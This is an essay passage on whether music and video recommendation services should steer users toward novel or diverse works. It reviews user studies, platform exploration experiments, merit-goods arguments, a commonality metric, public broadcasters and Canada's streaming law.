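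A service can't conclude that diversity is harmless just because nobody notices it, since contented users might still object to the policy if they knew about it. Their contentment also may not last if the service diversifies more heavily. In *It Ain't Easy*, a one-off news experiment with 715 people, extreme forms of diversification seemed to reduce satisfaction. Alves and colleagues call their own design an extreme case because it put a label on every second book, and they recommend using nudges more sparingly.

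### Variety, novelty and obscurity

Studies of "diversity" can also disagree because people may like one form of it and dislike another. In 2005, Cai-Nicolas Ziegler and colleagues tested book lists that covered a wider range of topics with more than 2,100 readers. These lists predicted readers' tastes less accurately, but readers were more satisfied with them, at least when they came from one common type of recommender. This result became a standard argument for judging recommenders by more than accuracy.

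In 2014, Michael Ekstrand and colleagues asked users of a film recommendation site to compare lists from different algorithms. Users preferred more varied lists but were less satisfied with lists that contained more films they didn't know. One explanation is that users have little reason to think an unfamiliar film is good, whereas recognising a few favourites helps them trust the rest of the list.

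People seem to be more satisfied with unfamiliar recommendations when these suit their tastes. Alves and colleagues cite a survey of more than 3,000 customers of a Chinese shopping app, in which serendipity affected satisfaction more than novelty alone did. In *RecField* (2026), a study of a tool for organising films, people tended not to know the films they added from the tool's recommendations, but the films were of kinds they usually liked. On average, they were slightly more satisfied with these films than with films they had found in other ways, though only 15 films came from the recommendations, compared with 93 from elsewhere.

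Obscurity is different, because a listener usually can't tell how many other people play a song. This may be why a track's popularity made no difference to skipping in the Spotify research described at the start. *Shifting Consumption towards Diverse Content on Music Streaming Platforms* (Hansen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021), the published version of that research, treats a skip as a sign of dissatisfaction. But the researchers didn't survey any listeners, and people sometimes skip songs they love because they're not in the mood for them.

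The Brazilian experiment provides even less evidence about obscure works. It promoted unfamiliar genres by labelling books as popular, so a service promoting a little-known author would need a different method. *Let Me Introduce You* (2026) proposes encouraging exploration with short introductions to songs, which at least give listeners some information about the music.

In the five-song example, the folk track D adds variety, but it may not be new to the listener. A folk song from their own library that they haven't played for years would add just as much variety. If people generally like variety more than novelty, a service could often satisfy them better by recommending songs like that, though it couldn't then claim to have introduced them to new music.

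### Longer tests by platforms

Companies often find that exploration (recommending things of uncertain appeal) has no effect on engagement or slightly reduces it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* that ordinary tests miss the main benefit. These tests split users into two groups that watch videos from the same catalogue. If exploration helps one group discover a good video, the recommender soon shows it to the other group, so the two groups' results end up similar.

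To get around this, Su and colleagues divided both the videos and the users on a short-video platform with billions of users. In one half of the experiment, the recommender reserved some places for new and little-watched videos. Each video lost this help once it had received enough positive reactions. Over three months, about 50 per cent more videos in this half than in the other went on to build large audiences without help, whether "large" meant 10,000 positive reactions or 10 million.

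Su and colleagues then tested whether viewers benefit from having more videos to discover. For four weeks, they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users. The number of satisfied users per day fell, and the drop grew over time. In another six-week test, a ranking system that gave videos of uncertain appeal a better chance of being shown increased the number of satisfied users, and people reacted positively to videos on 1.25 per cent more topics.

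This is some of the best evidence that exploration has later benefits, but it only indirectly links finding more good videos to satisfying more viewers. Hiding videos at random isn't the reverse of exploration, and Su and colleagues present the link as a hypothesis. For most of these users, they also estimated satisfaction with a model that predicts survey answers, rather than asking the users.

Exploration also doesn't necessarily benefit the users who are subjected to it. The first viewers of untested videos sit through many bad ones, and everyone who watches later gets the good ones. A platform could truthfully say that exploration makes its users better off as a group, even if a particular viewer has a worse evening because of it. As with a service that boosts small artists, that viewer's complaint would be about being used for other people's benefit, not about paternalism.

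Other tests have found smaller effects. In *PIE* (2023), personalised exploration didn't significantly change how much video people watched or whether they came back from day to day or week to week, but it did lead them to form more strong connections with creators.

More recent systems use language models to suggest interests that a user might develop. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model proposes new topics and another chooses the ones that similar viewers have responded to well. The researchers report gains in exploration and in "user satisfaction", by which they mean watch activity and the number of active users. When they had earlier trained the first model directly on people's reactions, it kept suggesting cats, toys and the K-pop group BTS. People react well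 to cat videos, so a system that learns only from reactions may stop exploring.

*NEXT* (2026) reports a test of several weeks on a video platform with about 100 million users. Watch time rose by 0.53 per cent and the number of different videos people saw rose by 0.51 per cent. It too counts watch time as evidence of satisfaction. *Serendipitous Recommendation with Multimodal LLM* (2025) reports a similar test, lasting more than 30 days, that improved the novelty and quality of recommendations compared with the platform's existing exploration methods. These results show that a company can offer more novelty without reducing watch time, but not that viewers were glad of it.

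When researchers have asked people directly, control again seems to help. *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (2023) describes a field experiment that gave users of a film site interactive ways to broaden their recommendations. Their engagement and general satisfaction improved, and some used these options to explore beyond what they normally watched.

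### Who and what the surveys miss

A satisfaction survey can make steering look better than it is if the people who dislike it have left. Suppose 100 listeners all rate a service 4 out of 5, and the service starts adding unfamiliar music. Eighty-five of them like this a little and would now rate the service 4.1. The other 15 hate it, would rate the service 2.5, and cancel. The average in the next survey rises from 4 to 4.1, although the average across the original 100 has fallen to 3.86.

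Heitz and colleagues recruited 265 people but sent the final survey to only 151, nearly all of whom had used the app for at least three hours. Liang and Willemsen didn't invite back several people who had spent very little time with their tool. In both studies, the people left out are the most likely to have disliked what they were given. This is less of a problem in the book study, because 73 per cent of the people without labels and 71 per cent of those with labels answered the questions. Counting satisfied users per day, as Su and colleagues do, also helps, because anyone who leaves is no longer counted.

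An average can also hide people who react in opposite ways. Nautilus' *Does Musical Taste Narrow with Age* reports on a study of more than 40,000 users of the music site Last.fm, which found that people explore widely as they enter adulthood and then gradually settle into what they know. The same dose of new music might delight a listener of 20 and annoy one of 50. (It isn't always easy to predict who will be open to steering. In the Brazilian study, readers who named more favourite genres were no easier to nudge.)

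The length of tests is a bigger problem. In Knight's model, the benefits of unfamiliar music arrive after a typical test has ended, so a few weeks of slightly lower satisfaction could be the start of a lasting gain or, as the electronic-music study suggests, just a loss. *Practical Evaluation of Repeated Recommendations* (2020) is a little more encouraging. It followed up with listeners a month after introducing them to new songs, and found that they were more likely to have gone back to a song if they had heard it more often during the experiment. But a month is short compared with the years over which people form their tastes.

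In research at Spotify, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020, *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*) found that as people's listening became more varied, they relied less on algorithmic recommendations and more on music they had found themselves. This doesn't prove that recommendations were holding them back, since people who are becoming more curious may search more. But it does mean that a long study needs a comparison group, or researchers may credit the service with broader taste that listeners developed on their own.

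### Do services owe people novelty?

Some philosophers think that whether a service should steer people towards novelty depends on the results of studies like these. In *Ethical Obligations to Provide Novelty*, Golden and Danks consider whether TikTok should have a "novelty bias", meaning that it deliberately shows people new or different videos that it predicts they will enjoy less. Users might benefit in ways such as the pleasure of novelty itself and exposure to new ideas, cultures and opportunities, but they would probably enjoy some of the videos less. Creators might gain attention and income, or lose access to the audience they wanted.

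Golden and Danks assume that users and creators are free to leave TikTok, and infer that the company has no special moral obligations to them. But TikTok wants to keep both groups, so it has a self-interested reason to care about their interests. Golden and Danks conclude that TikTok ought to include a novelty bias if and only if users and creators gain value from it. They allow an exception if bad publicity would hurt the company much more than any change in engagement. They say nobody yet knows whether users or creators do gain.

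It seems odd to call this an ethical obligation when it rests so heavily on the company's interests. If TikTok could keep people watching without giving them anything they valued, it would have little self-interested reason to change. The assumption that people can leave freely is also less safe for a music service, where leaving can mean losing years of playlists and listening history. The conclusion also doesn't settle what to do if musicians gain and listeners lose, although Golden and Danks think the effect on creators depends largely on the effect on users.

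Viganò rejects the condition that users must gain, for the reason given earlier, but the condition fits the evidence that people differ. If a service owes novelty only to people who gain from it, the service can't use an average across all users to decide what to do for any one of them. The listener who chose classical and wanted the real thing has a stronger claim to unfamiliar music than someone who has skipped every folk song for a year.

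## Do some works deserve promotion even if few people ask for them?

If a service owes novelty only to listeners who gain from it, it has no duty to promote a song that hardly anyone enjoys. Many people think some works deserve promotion anyway. Governments pay for opera and poetry that could not survive on sales alone, and defenders of diversity terms sometimes say that folk music or independent film deserves an audience however few people click on it. This claim can mean several things, and only some of them put someone else's judgement above the listener's.

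### Musgrave's merit goods

In the 1950s, the economist Richard Musgrave introduced the term "merit goods" for things a government pays for because it thinks people would otherwise consume too little of them. His examples included free school lunches and low-cost housing, as Cserne and Desmarais-Tremblay (2021) explain in *Merit goods*, and later the arts and cultural heritage. National defence protects everybody in a country whether or not they have paid for it, but a school lunch feeds one child, and parents could buy it themselves. Musgrave also raised the possibility of demerit goods, such as alcohol and tobacco, which governments might discourage.

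Many economists disliked the idea of merit goods because it conflicts with consumer sovereignty. In *The normative problem of merit goods in perspective*, Desmarais-Tremblay (2016) divides that principle into two parts. The first is that people choose rationally and know what is good for them, and the second is that only individuals' preferences should count in judging how well off a society is. Charles McLure, a former student of Musgrave's, argued in 1968 that a theory built on individual preferences had no room for merit goods, and called the concept "a normatively empty box". His objection has some force, because saying that folk music has merit doesn't explain why anyone may promote it to people who would rather hear something else.

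### Three arguments for promoting folk

One possible reason is that people misjudge what is good for them. Musgrave thought that advertising distorted what people wanted and that something should counteract it. In the 1960s another economist, John Head, tried to make the idea of merit goods more respectable, partly by treating them as a remedy for ignorance and irrational choices. A service relies on this argument if it promotes folk music on the grounds that listeners would be better off with more of it than they choose. The argument is plainly paternalistic and requires evidence of mistaken choices, and there is little such evidence for music.

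Another argument treats a varied culture as a public good. Economists call a good public if nobody can be shut out of it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, as with clean air. Musical variety may be partly a public good. Pop songwriters borrow from folk, so someone who never plays a folk record may still hear better pop because other people play them. This argument doesn't assume that anyone chooses badly, because it is sensible for people to underpay for public goods when they will get the benefit whether they pay or not.

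The third argument is that people want things as citizens that they don't buy as customers. Musgrave came to prefer this explanation late in life. In a 1987 dictionary entry, quoted in *Musgrave and the Idea of Community* (Desmarais-Tremblay, 2021), he says that members of a community come to share certain values, such as regard for historic sites, learning and the arts. They may then support public spending on these things "even though own preferences speak otherwise". In a later edition of the entry, *Merit Goods* (Musgrave, 2018), he says that the term "merit goods" applies best where community values restrain individual choice.

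Suppose a listener never plays folk but would pay 50p a year to keep it alive, perhaps because their grandparents sang it. A million other subscribers feel the same way, and £200,000 a year would keep enough clubs and small labels going. Together they would pay £500,000, but no single 50p makes a difference, so nobody sends one. Their listening records show no interest in folk. If the service added 20p a year to each of their subscriptions and gave the money to folk musicians, it would be doing what they want without assuming that any of them has poor taste.

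This listener has offered money, though, and a diversity term takes listening time instead. In the five-song example, replacing the pop track C with the folk track D reduced plays by an average of one for every five times the list appeared, or 100 plays a year if the listener opens the app 500 times. If they pay £120 a year for 12,000 plays, each play costs a penny, so the swap costs them about £1, twice what they were willing to give. These figures are invented, but paying for folk is still different from listening to it, so a wish for folk to survive is a much better reason for a levy than for changing what this person hears.

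There is some evidence that people value art they rarely seek out. Rushton (2000), in *Public Funding of Controversial Art*, cites European surveys in which people said they were willing to pay taxes for art forms they seldom went to see. But saying so in a survey commits them to little, and voting for an arts subsidy commits them to only slightly more, since one vote almost never decides an election. So a person's votes aren't necessarily a better guide to their values than their purchases.

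Rushton also imagines someone who can't be bothered to go to the symphony but feels they ought to want to. That person has an aim for themselves as well as for the culture, so a service that nudged them towards Brahms would help them with an aim they already have. But in Rushton's example they conclude only that their taxes may pay for other people's concerts, and they don't ask for help to go themselves.

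### The Peacock Committee's compromise

In 1985, Margaret Thatcher's government asked a committee led by the economist Alan Peacock whether the BBC should carry advertising. The BBC got most of its money from the licence fee, a compulsory charge on households with a television. The committee tried to serve people as both customers and citizens. In its 1986 report, it rejected advertising and made consumer sovereignty its long-term goal. It hoped viewers would eventually pay directly for the programmes they wanted.

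Although the committee took consumer sovereignty very seriously, it wanted to keep some public funding for programmes that people would support as citizens and taxpayers but that too few would pay for as viewers. It proposed a separate body to distribute this money, and broadcasters other than the BBC would also be able to apply.

Public money helps determine what gets made, while viewers choose what to watch. A music service could do the same by paying folk musicians out of a levy while ranking songs only by what each listener is likely to want. The paternalism objection would then not apply, because the service would not be recommending folk songs to improve its listeners.

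But Britain had only four television channels in 1986, so plenty of people would come across a subsidised programme in an evening slot. A subsidised song now enters a vast catalogue and may reach nobody. Paying for works without making them visible could therefore fail to achieve what the citizens wanted. They might have to accept some promotion too, preferably in a labelled row.

### Titian and the football

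The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) made the best-known liberal case for state support of art in 1985. Hume (2024), in *Neutrality, Cultural Literacy, and Arts Funding*, quotes Dworkin's rule for himself that a government may not justify its spending by assuming that looking at a Titian is a more worthwhile way to live than watching football on television.

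Dworkin also thought it was a mistake to ask economists what culture people want, because people's culture has already shaped their wants. He looked instead at what a culture makes possible. He compared it to a shared language, which can be richer or poorer and which everyone uses, including people who never read poetry. A rich cultural structure, in his words, "multiplies distinct possibilities or opportunities of value". He saw people alive now as trustees of that structure for later generations. On this view, a state can support folk music without claiming that folk fans live better than pop fans, because it is preserving tunes, techniques and ways of singing that later musicians and listeners may want to use.

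Liberal critics doubt that this argument keeps to Dworkin's own principle of neutrality, under which a state should not favour one reasonable view of the good life over another. ArtsJournal's *liberal arts* (2026) puts the principle bluntly, as the view that the state has no business telling people what art they ought to value. John Rawls, whose work Dworkin built on, thought each generation should pass on the culture it inherited but had no duty to enlarge it, and that people who wanted more art could pool their money to pay for it. Rushton finds Rawls's position more consistent than Dworkin's, and suspects that Dworkin started out wanting to fund high culture and then looked for liberal reasons to do so.

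The word "rich" is a problem because someone might reasonably prefer a simpler culture with fewer styles and stronger traditions. A government that pays for complexity takes sides against that person. Preserving folk music is easier to defend than paying for new experiments, since even Rawls accepted a duty to pass on what already exists.

Hume tries to save the argument for public funding by replacing richness with cultural literacy, meaning people's ability to understand the different lives around them. Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man* gives readers, especially white readers, some sense of a black man's life in segregated America. People who never read the book may still benefit because their neighbours understand them better.

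Jonathan Quong objects that libraries, galleries and opera houses can charge for entry, so what they provide isn't a public good. Hume answers that private benefits can add up to a shared one, as they do with public transport. A train ride benefits the passenger, but if enough people take the train instead of driving, everyone breathes cleaner air.

Another philosopher, Harry Brighouse, objects that arts funding will always look partial, because people associate works of art, but not motorways, with particular ways of life, such as Christian or Muslim ones. Hume replies that people suspect governments of favouritism over motorways too, particularly when one runs past their house, and that nobody concludes that the state should stop building them. What matters is whether the policy serves a shared good effectively compared with the alternatives. If it doesn't, people may fairly suspect that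 the official reason isn't the real one.

That last condition is hard for a diversity term to meet. A service that promotes folk music to improve understanding between communities would have to show that hearing one folk song between two pop songs has this effect, and that a radio documentary or school music lessons wouldn't work better.

The train comparison gives the service a reason to find listeners for folk music, since a tradition can't enrich anything if nobody hears it. But the air can get cleaner without every driver taking the train, and folk can survive without every listener playing it. A sensible service would look for the people most likely to enjoy it. A fixed bonus for folk does this badly because it is the same for every listener. The public-good argument therefore supports getting folk an audience, but gives little reason to keep recommending it to reluctant listeners.

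### Tastes that are still forming

Georgina Born, an anthropologist of music, Fernando Diaz, a computer scientist, and several colleagues make a more ambitious argument. It begins with how engineers picture the listener when they build a music recommender. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Music Recommendation, and the Curation of Culture* (Born, Morris and colleagues, 2021), engineers imagine someone who faces more music than they could ever hear and needs help managing it. They also expect this person's taste to develop along lines worked out from the behaviour of millions of others. This model leaves out listeners whose taste changes in jumps, or who take up a style out of contrariness or as a joke.

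Born and Diaz have since put the point more strongly. They argue that taste is always developing and that what people hear shapes it, so whoever chooses the music is partly responsible for the result. They say designers instead assume that listeners arrive with fully formed tastes and want more of the same. Born and Diaz draw on the German literary theorist Hans Robert Jauss, who held that audiences approach each new work with expectations formed by others in its genre. A good work meets some of these expectations and exceeds others. A recommender that relies on past listening can lead people from one work to another only if earlier listeners have made the same move.

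"Fully formed" is too strong. Born and colleagues themselves describe how a service revises its picture of a listener with every play and skip, and the tests at YouTube show companies deliberately trying out music that is new to people. A fairer complaint, which seems true, is that services let taste change without anyone judging whether the change is good. But the critic of paternalism disputes that a service should make that judgment, and showing that someone's taste is still developing doesn't settle who should shape it.

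Born and Diaz look to public service broadcasters for guidance on what a recommender should aim at, and emphasise quality, diversity and shared experience. Born spent two years observing the BBC from the inside. In the late 1990s, its pop station, Radio 1, had to explain why the public should pay for something that commercial stations already provided. It adopted the motto "New Music First" and played new British bands that its rivals thought too risky.

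Part of Born and Diaz's case is about the good of people other than the user. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), which Born and Diaz helped to write, quotes the cultural theorist Stuart Hall's view that the quality of life of ethnic minorities depends on "the whole society knowing more about the 'black experience'". If he was right, black listeners lose something when white listeners never hear black musicians, and a service that changes this isn't being paternalistic towards the white listeners. But Born and Diaz also want services to help users develop as listeners for their own good, which is paternalistic unless the users have asked for that help. The two parts of the case also need different evidence. Showing that users had become more discerning listeners wouldn't support Hall's claim, which is about relations between groups.

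### What commonality measures

To make shared experience something an engineer could aim for, Ferraro and colleagues devised a measure called commonality. Editors first choose categories of work that they think everyone should know something about. The measure then estimates how familiar each user becomes with a category, from how many of its works appear in their list and how far down the list they are likely to read:

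familiarity = sum, over each position k, of (chance that the user stops at k) × (share of the category's works in the first k places)

Suppose the editors choose a folk category of four songs, one of which is D. Half of all users stop reading after the first song, a quarter after the second and an eighth after the third. With the list A, D, B, a user's familiarity with folk is (0.25 × 0.25) + (0.125 × 0.25), or about 0.09. It would be about 0.22 with D at the top, and it is zero with the all-pop list.

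Commonality is what you get by multiplying together the familiarity of every user. Most measures of diversity take an average instead, and the choice makes a big difference:

| | Listener 1 | Listener 2 | Listener 3 | Average | Commonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some folk for everyone | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |
| More folk for two listeners, none for the third | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

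With an average, extra folk for one person can make up for its absence from someone else's list. With multiplication it can't, so a service scores well only if it reaches everybody. (With thousands of users the product becomes minute, and the researchers work with its logarithm.)

Ferraro and colleagues tried the measure on existing data about films, music and books. They chose the categories themselves, picking ones that recommenders tend to neglect, such as female directors, independent films and musicians from various parts of Africa and Asia. They then ranked algorithms by commonality and by older measures, and compared the rankings. Commonality was almost unrelated to accuracy for films and books and moderately related to it for music. It agreed fairly closely with the usual measure of variety within a list, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.85, so a service that already tracks variety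 would learn something new from it, but perhaps not much. When the researchers added more works from the chosen categories to people's lists, commonality rose and accuracy gradually fell.

No listeners took part in these tests, and a work counts as familiar if it merely appeared where a user would probably have seen it. Someone who skips D after two seconds counts as much as someone who plays it all week. The formula also assumes that everyone starts out knowing equally little. Born and Diaz acknowledge that listeners wouldn't know they had shared an experience, since a service presents each song as a personal choice even when it has recommended the same song to the whole country. By contrast, people who watched the same broadcast could talk about it the next day because they knew others had seen it.

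Commonality is also hard to reconcile with the right to switch steering off. If the third listener in the table opts out of folk, the score for the whole service drops to zero, however much folk the other two hear. A company trying to maximise commonality would therefore have a strong reason to remove the switch. It could instead calculate the score only for people who leave steering on, but that would abandon the measure's purpose of reaching everyone.

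### Who judges, and who can overrule them?

Born and Diaz insist that none of this is elitist. They don't rank opera above pop, and they think listeners can develop within popular and folk music as much as within classical. They also think that what counts as quality or innovation depends on the genre. They want editors to speak for what they call a value community, meaning people who share an interest in some kind of music, know a lot about it and argue about what is good. The editors would be accountable to that community, so that a few experts don't decide alone.

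This answers the worry about one kind of elitism, the belief that a few prestigious arts are better than what most people enjoy. Hume observes that this worry is also less pressing for public funding now that many funders support a much wider range of work than ballet and old masters. The defence is weaker against a different worry, that a small group decides what everybody else hears.

People who love folk can judge which folk songs are good, but they have no special knowledge of how much folk a pop fan should hear, and so of how to set λ, the weight on diversity. They also have an obvious interest in that choice. The pop fan isn't a member of the folk community and has no say in choosing its editors. If the editors promote too much folk, the community they answer to will probably be pleased, and pop fans will have nobody to complain to.

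The editors' categories don't capture quality either, since a category such as "female artists" contains both good and bad records. Ferraro and colleagues treat promoting neglected groups as valuable in itself and as likely to bring in more varied music. That view is reasonable, but it is a claim about fairness rather than about which songs deserve to be heard.

Engineers who tune a ranking for engagement also decide what millions of people hear, and no value community oversees them. Still, if editors want authority over other people's listening in the name of citizenship, they need to answer to citizens in general. They could publish their categories, their reasons and the number of places they have reserved. A panel that included ordinary subscribers as well as enthusiasts could set that number and review it each year, and the folk community would choose the songs to fill those places.

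### From false news to narrow taste

Unlike most defenders of steering, the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham accept that some of what they recommend is paternalistic and argue that platforms should do it anyway.

They borrow Shane Ryan's definition of paternalism. You act paternalistically towards someone if you act regardless of what you believe they wish, just because you think it might advance their interests, values or good. An act can be paternalistic without interfering with the person's freedom. In one of their examples, Molly knows that Ray is a careless cook, has no smoke alarm and would turn down an offer to buy him one, so she buys him one without asking. Epistemic paternalism is paternalism that aims to improve what someone knows or believes.

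Rubel, Castro and Pham's main example is Click-Gap, which Facebook announced in 2019. It compared the traffic a website got from Facebook with its traffic from the rest of the internet. A site that did very well on Facebook and poorly everywhere else was probably exploiting Facebook's ranking, so Facebook ranked its posts lower. They argue that this respected users' autonomy, because most people want their beliefs to be accurate and on reflection would be glad not to have picked up false ones. The policy could also prevent serious harm, for example by slowing the spread of vaccine misinformation. They similarly favour giving members of closed online groups links to opposing views.

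These reasons are much weaker for music. People who learn that a belief is false have a reason to give it up, but a pop fan who learns that critics prefer folk has no such reason to stop enjoying pop. A narrow playlist also doesn't put anyone else at risk, as refusing a vaccine can.

Some of the argument carries over. A service could build a Click-Gap for songs by comparing how often people play a track because the service presented it to them with how often they search for it. A song with millions of plays from autoplay queues and hardly any from searches may owe its relevance score to where the service placed it. Lowering that score would correct a misleading number without judging anyone's taste. But the correction wouldn't favour folk in particular, and it would be unfair to new artists, whom listeners don't yet know to search for.

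Listeners can also have false beliefs about music. Someone who has heard only two folk songs may think that all folk songs are slow and sad. Whether this belief is worth correcting depends on what the listener cares about. Rubel, Castro and Pham hold that people are better off epistemically only if they learn something about a question that interests them. They give the distance between two grains of sand in the Sahara as an example of knowledge that may be no use to anybody. Knowing the range of tempos in folk music may likewise be no use to a listener who isn't curious about the genre.

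Most listeners care about what else they would enjoy. Listening only to pop for years gives them one-sided evidence about this, much as a partisan news feed does about politics. That is a good reason for a service to play them a few folk songs, but only until they have heard enough to know whether they like folk.

Some defenders of merit goods would say that the listener is still mistaken, because folk is better music than they realise. Suppose that artistic quality is a matter of fact and the defenders are right about folk. A person can still agree that Bach wrote greater music than anything on their cooking playlist, and put the playlist on because it suits the evening better. That person has made no error about Bach for the service to correct.

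## Does it matter who does the steering?

Pop fans would have nobody to complain to if folk enthusiasts controlled what a music service promoted. An ordinary company's customers can at least cancel, a public broadcaster's audience can complain to whoever oversees it, and voters can remove a government that tells streaming services what to promote. These remedies fail in different ways:

| | Commercial platform | Public broadcaster | Government that orders platforms to steer |
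|---|---|---|---|
| Main motive | Income | A public mission, which may include educating the audience | Cultural, economic or political aims |
| How a user can leave | Cancel, and lose playlists and listening history | Stop watching, though often not stop paying | Find a service that the order doesn't cover |
| Who can hold it to account | Customers, investors and regulators | Parliament and an oversight board | Voters and courts, if they are free to act |
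| What it publishes | Often little more than the law requires | Its mission and editorial codes, and sometimes its ranking methods | Usually the order, but not necessarily how each platform carries it out |

The biggest difference between steering by a company and steering required by law is how easily users can avoid it. A listener who dislikes how much folk one service promotes can try a rival, but if the law requires every large service to promote folk, switching to another large service won't help. It then matters more whether users have another way to avoid the steering, such as a setting that turns it off.

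### When is a public broadcaster paternalistic?

Public broadcasters have long had a reputation for deciding what is good for their audiences. In *Merely Facilitating or Actively Stimulating Diverse Media Choices*, Helberger (2015) asks whether recommenders that nudge people towards diverse programmes would be a new form of paternalism. The old complaint was that broadcasters were too remote to know what viewers wanted. A broadcaster with a recommender can know a great deal about each viewer and could use that knowledge to show them what it thinks they ought to see.

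Helberger is sympathetic to the nudges. Broadcasters spend heavily on varied programmes, but people don't necessarily watch them, and more choice can even lead them to choose more narrowly. According to *Public Service Media and Exposure Diversity* (2015), a British select committee envisaged the BBC encouraging people to take in diverse viewpoints from outside sources, though it had news in mind.

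According to Helberger, whether such nudges are paternalistic depends on the relationship between the broadcaster and its audience. The word comes from the family, where the father knows more, has more power, and is hard to escape. A broadcaster that collects only the data its recommendations need is less like a father than one that records everything its viewers do. The broadcaster should also have a clearly defined mission. A nudge that aims to help people become more independent resembles education, whereas manipulation exploits the imbalance of power and makes people more dependent.

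Procedural safeguards matter as well. A broadcaster should publish the main considerations behind its recommendations so that people can hold it to them. When Helberger was writing, most editorial codes were little help because they covered how journalists produce stories, not how software recommends them. There was also no agreed measure of when someone's viewing is diverse enough, so it was hard to tell whether a broadcaster had done what it promised or gone too far.

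Finally, users must be able to opt out without being penalized. Dutch public broadcasters once blocked people from their websites unless they accepted tracking cookies. The data protection authority objected that people had no other way to get the broadcasters' online information. Helberger concludes that people must always be able to watch and read without being tracked or targeted, and calls opting out "the ultimate form of holding the media accountable".

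These are good tests of how much harm a broadcaster could do and how easily people could stop it, but less good tests of paternalism. A broadcaster might publish its rules, collect very little data and provide an off switch, and still promote opera because it thinks its viewers choose badly. Quong's definition would count this as paternalistic. Helberger's safeguards would make it much less serious, since a viewer could find out about the policy, complain and turn it off.

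Helberger thinks audiences will accept recommendations more readily from a broadcaster they trust, but their trust also gives the broadcaster more power to persuade them. People may treat a public broadcaster's suggestion as advice but a streaming company's as a sales pitch.

### A broadcaster that explains its recommender

ZDF, a German national public broadcaster, has tried to build its public mission into the recommender for its streaming service. Two of its engineers, Andreas Grün and Xenia Neufeld, described the work in 2023. ZDF measures how diverse and fair its recommendations are, as well as how useful they are to viewers. It publishes explanations of its algorithms and these measures, and invites audience feedback. The engineers also reduced the system's bias towards programmes that were already popular and added exploration, to give other programmes a better chance of finding viewers.

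ZDF does well on Helberger's test of openness, since a viewer who objects to the policy can find out what it is. ZDF also answers to a television council, whose members come from groups such as churches, trade unions and the federal states. The council is closer than anything at a commercial service to the panel of enthusiasts and ordinary subscribers suggested earlier.

Viewers can't leave a public broadcaster as completely as they can leave a commercial service. German households pay a broadcasting levy whether or not they watch ZDF, so they can avoid its recommendations but can't withdraw their money in protest. ZDF's motives for steering viewers are also mixed, since giving neglected programmes a fair chance helps the people who made them as well as broadening what viewers see. Measures of what a recommender shows can't establish whether viewers are glad to have seen it.

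### Canada: ordering the result

The Online Streaming Act, which became law in April 2023, extended Canada's broadcasting rules to streaming services. Under the amended *Broadcasting Act* (Government of Canada, 1991), online services "shall clearly promote and recommend Canadian programming" in English, French and Indigenous languages. Any means they use to control what people see must also let people discover that programming. The aims of the broadcasting system include national identity, cultural sovereignty and jobs for Canadians, as well as serving audiences' preferences and offering a balance of "information, enlightenment and entertainment". Most of these aims are cultural or economic, but "enlightenment" suggests that Parliament also wanted to improve viewers.

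Canada's broadcasting regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), can set conditions on how services present programmes, including how easy Canadian ones are to discover. But the *Broadcasting Act* forbids it to require "a specific computer algorithm or source code". The CRTC must also publish each proposed order, let interested people comment, and publish the final version.

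While the bill was before Parliament, YouTube led the campaign against it. In the post *Canada*, Mohan (2022), a senior executive at the company, predicted that YouTube's home page would follow the regulator's priorities instead of users' interests. Mohan also predicted that the policy would backfire, because viewers would skip Canadian videos they hadn't wanted, and YouTube's systems would treat the skips as a sign of dislike and recommend those videos less worldwide. More than 90 per cent of watch time on Canadian channels came from outside Canada, so the loss to Canadian creators could be large.

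The system in the YouTube Music tests similarly cancelled out the bonus for new releases when users didn't click on them. But YouTube decides what its systems learn from a skip. It could give less weight to skips of videos it promoted only because of the law, much as it corrected for prominent positions in another of those tests. Mohan's description of the existing home page as a response to what users want is also open to the earlier objections, since YouTube chose to infer those wants from clicks, watch time, shares and likes.

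Other critics thought the ban on dictating algorithms would make little difference. OpenMedia's *Online Streaming Act Bill C-11 repeats Bill C-10's mistakes* calls it a "purely cosmetic fix" because the CRTC could still demand a particular result. Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, seemed to agree about how the power would work. The Logic's *CRTC will promote Canadian content by ordering streamers to manipulate algorithms* reports that Scott told senators the regulator couldn't intervene directly in how each service chose what to show, but would have the companies manipulate their algorithms themselves.

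The government replied with binding instructions to the CRTC. In June 2023, it proposed in the Canada Gazette that the CRTC promote Canadian works in ways that respect users' choice and, where possible, increase it. The final version, the Government of Canada's *Order Issuing Directions to the CRTC* (2023), directs the CRTC to prefer outcome-based rules that minimise the need for services to change their algorithms. The CRTC must also leave programmes by social media creators, including podcasts, out of its rules, which removes much of what worried YouTube.

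The promise about algorithms protects companies more than users. Suppose the folk song D is Canadian and the CRTC requires one Canadian song in every list of three. The service could raise λ, reserve a place or have an employee add D by hand. In each case the service keeps control of its code, but the listener still loses C. The promise to respect choice matters more to users, but its effect depends on what the CRTC asks for.

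### From showing to watching

So far the CRTC has set few detailed requirements. Its policy of 21 May 2026 defines works as discoverable if they are available and visible to audiences, including people who aren't looking for them. The CRTC decided against standard requirements for the whole industry because no measure of visibility is widely accepted and services define Canadian works differently. Instead, each service will propose commitments and report on them. The CRTC expects to do its first review after three years of reports.

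The policy suggests that services could, for example, let people filter for French-language works, which gives them more control. But the CRTC also wants services to put Canadian works in their general recommendations and playlists, not only in special Canadian sections. This is understandable, because viewers can easily ignore a special section. Mixing the works in also makes the steering harder to notice and avoid, though, which is why a separate, labelled row seemed the better way to promote folk.

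Another suggestion is to set targets for how much Canadian work people watch or listen to. Such a target treats users quite differently from a target for visibility. Suppose people play 2 per cent of the Canadian titles a service shows them and 5 per cent of the others. If Canadian titles fill a fifth of the places, they get about 9 per cent of the plays. To reach a fifth of the plays, they would need 38 per cent of the places. If people liked them less and played only 1 per cent of them, they would need 56 per cent:

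| Share of Canadian titles people play when shown them | Places needed for a fifth of what people see | Places needed for a fifth of what people play |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 20 per cent | 38 per cent |
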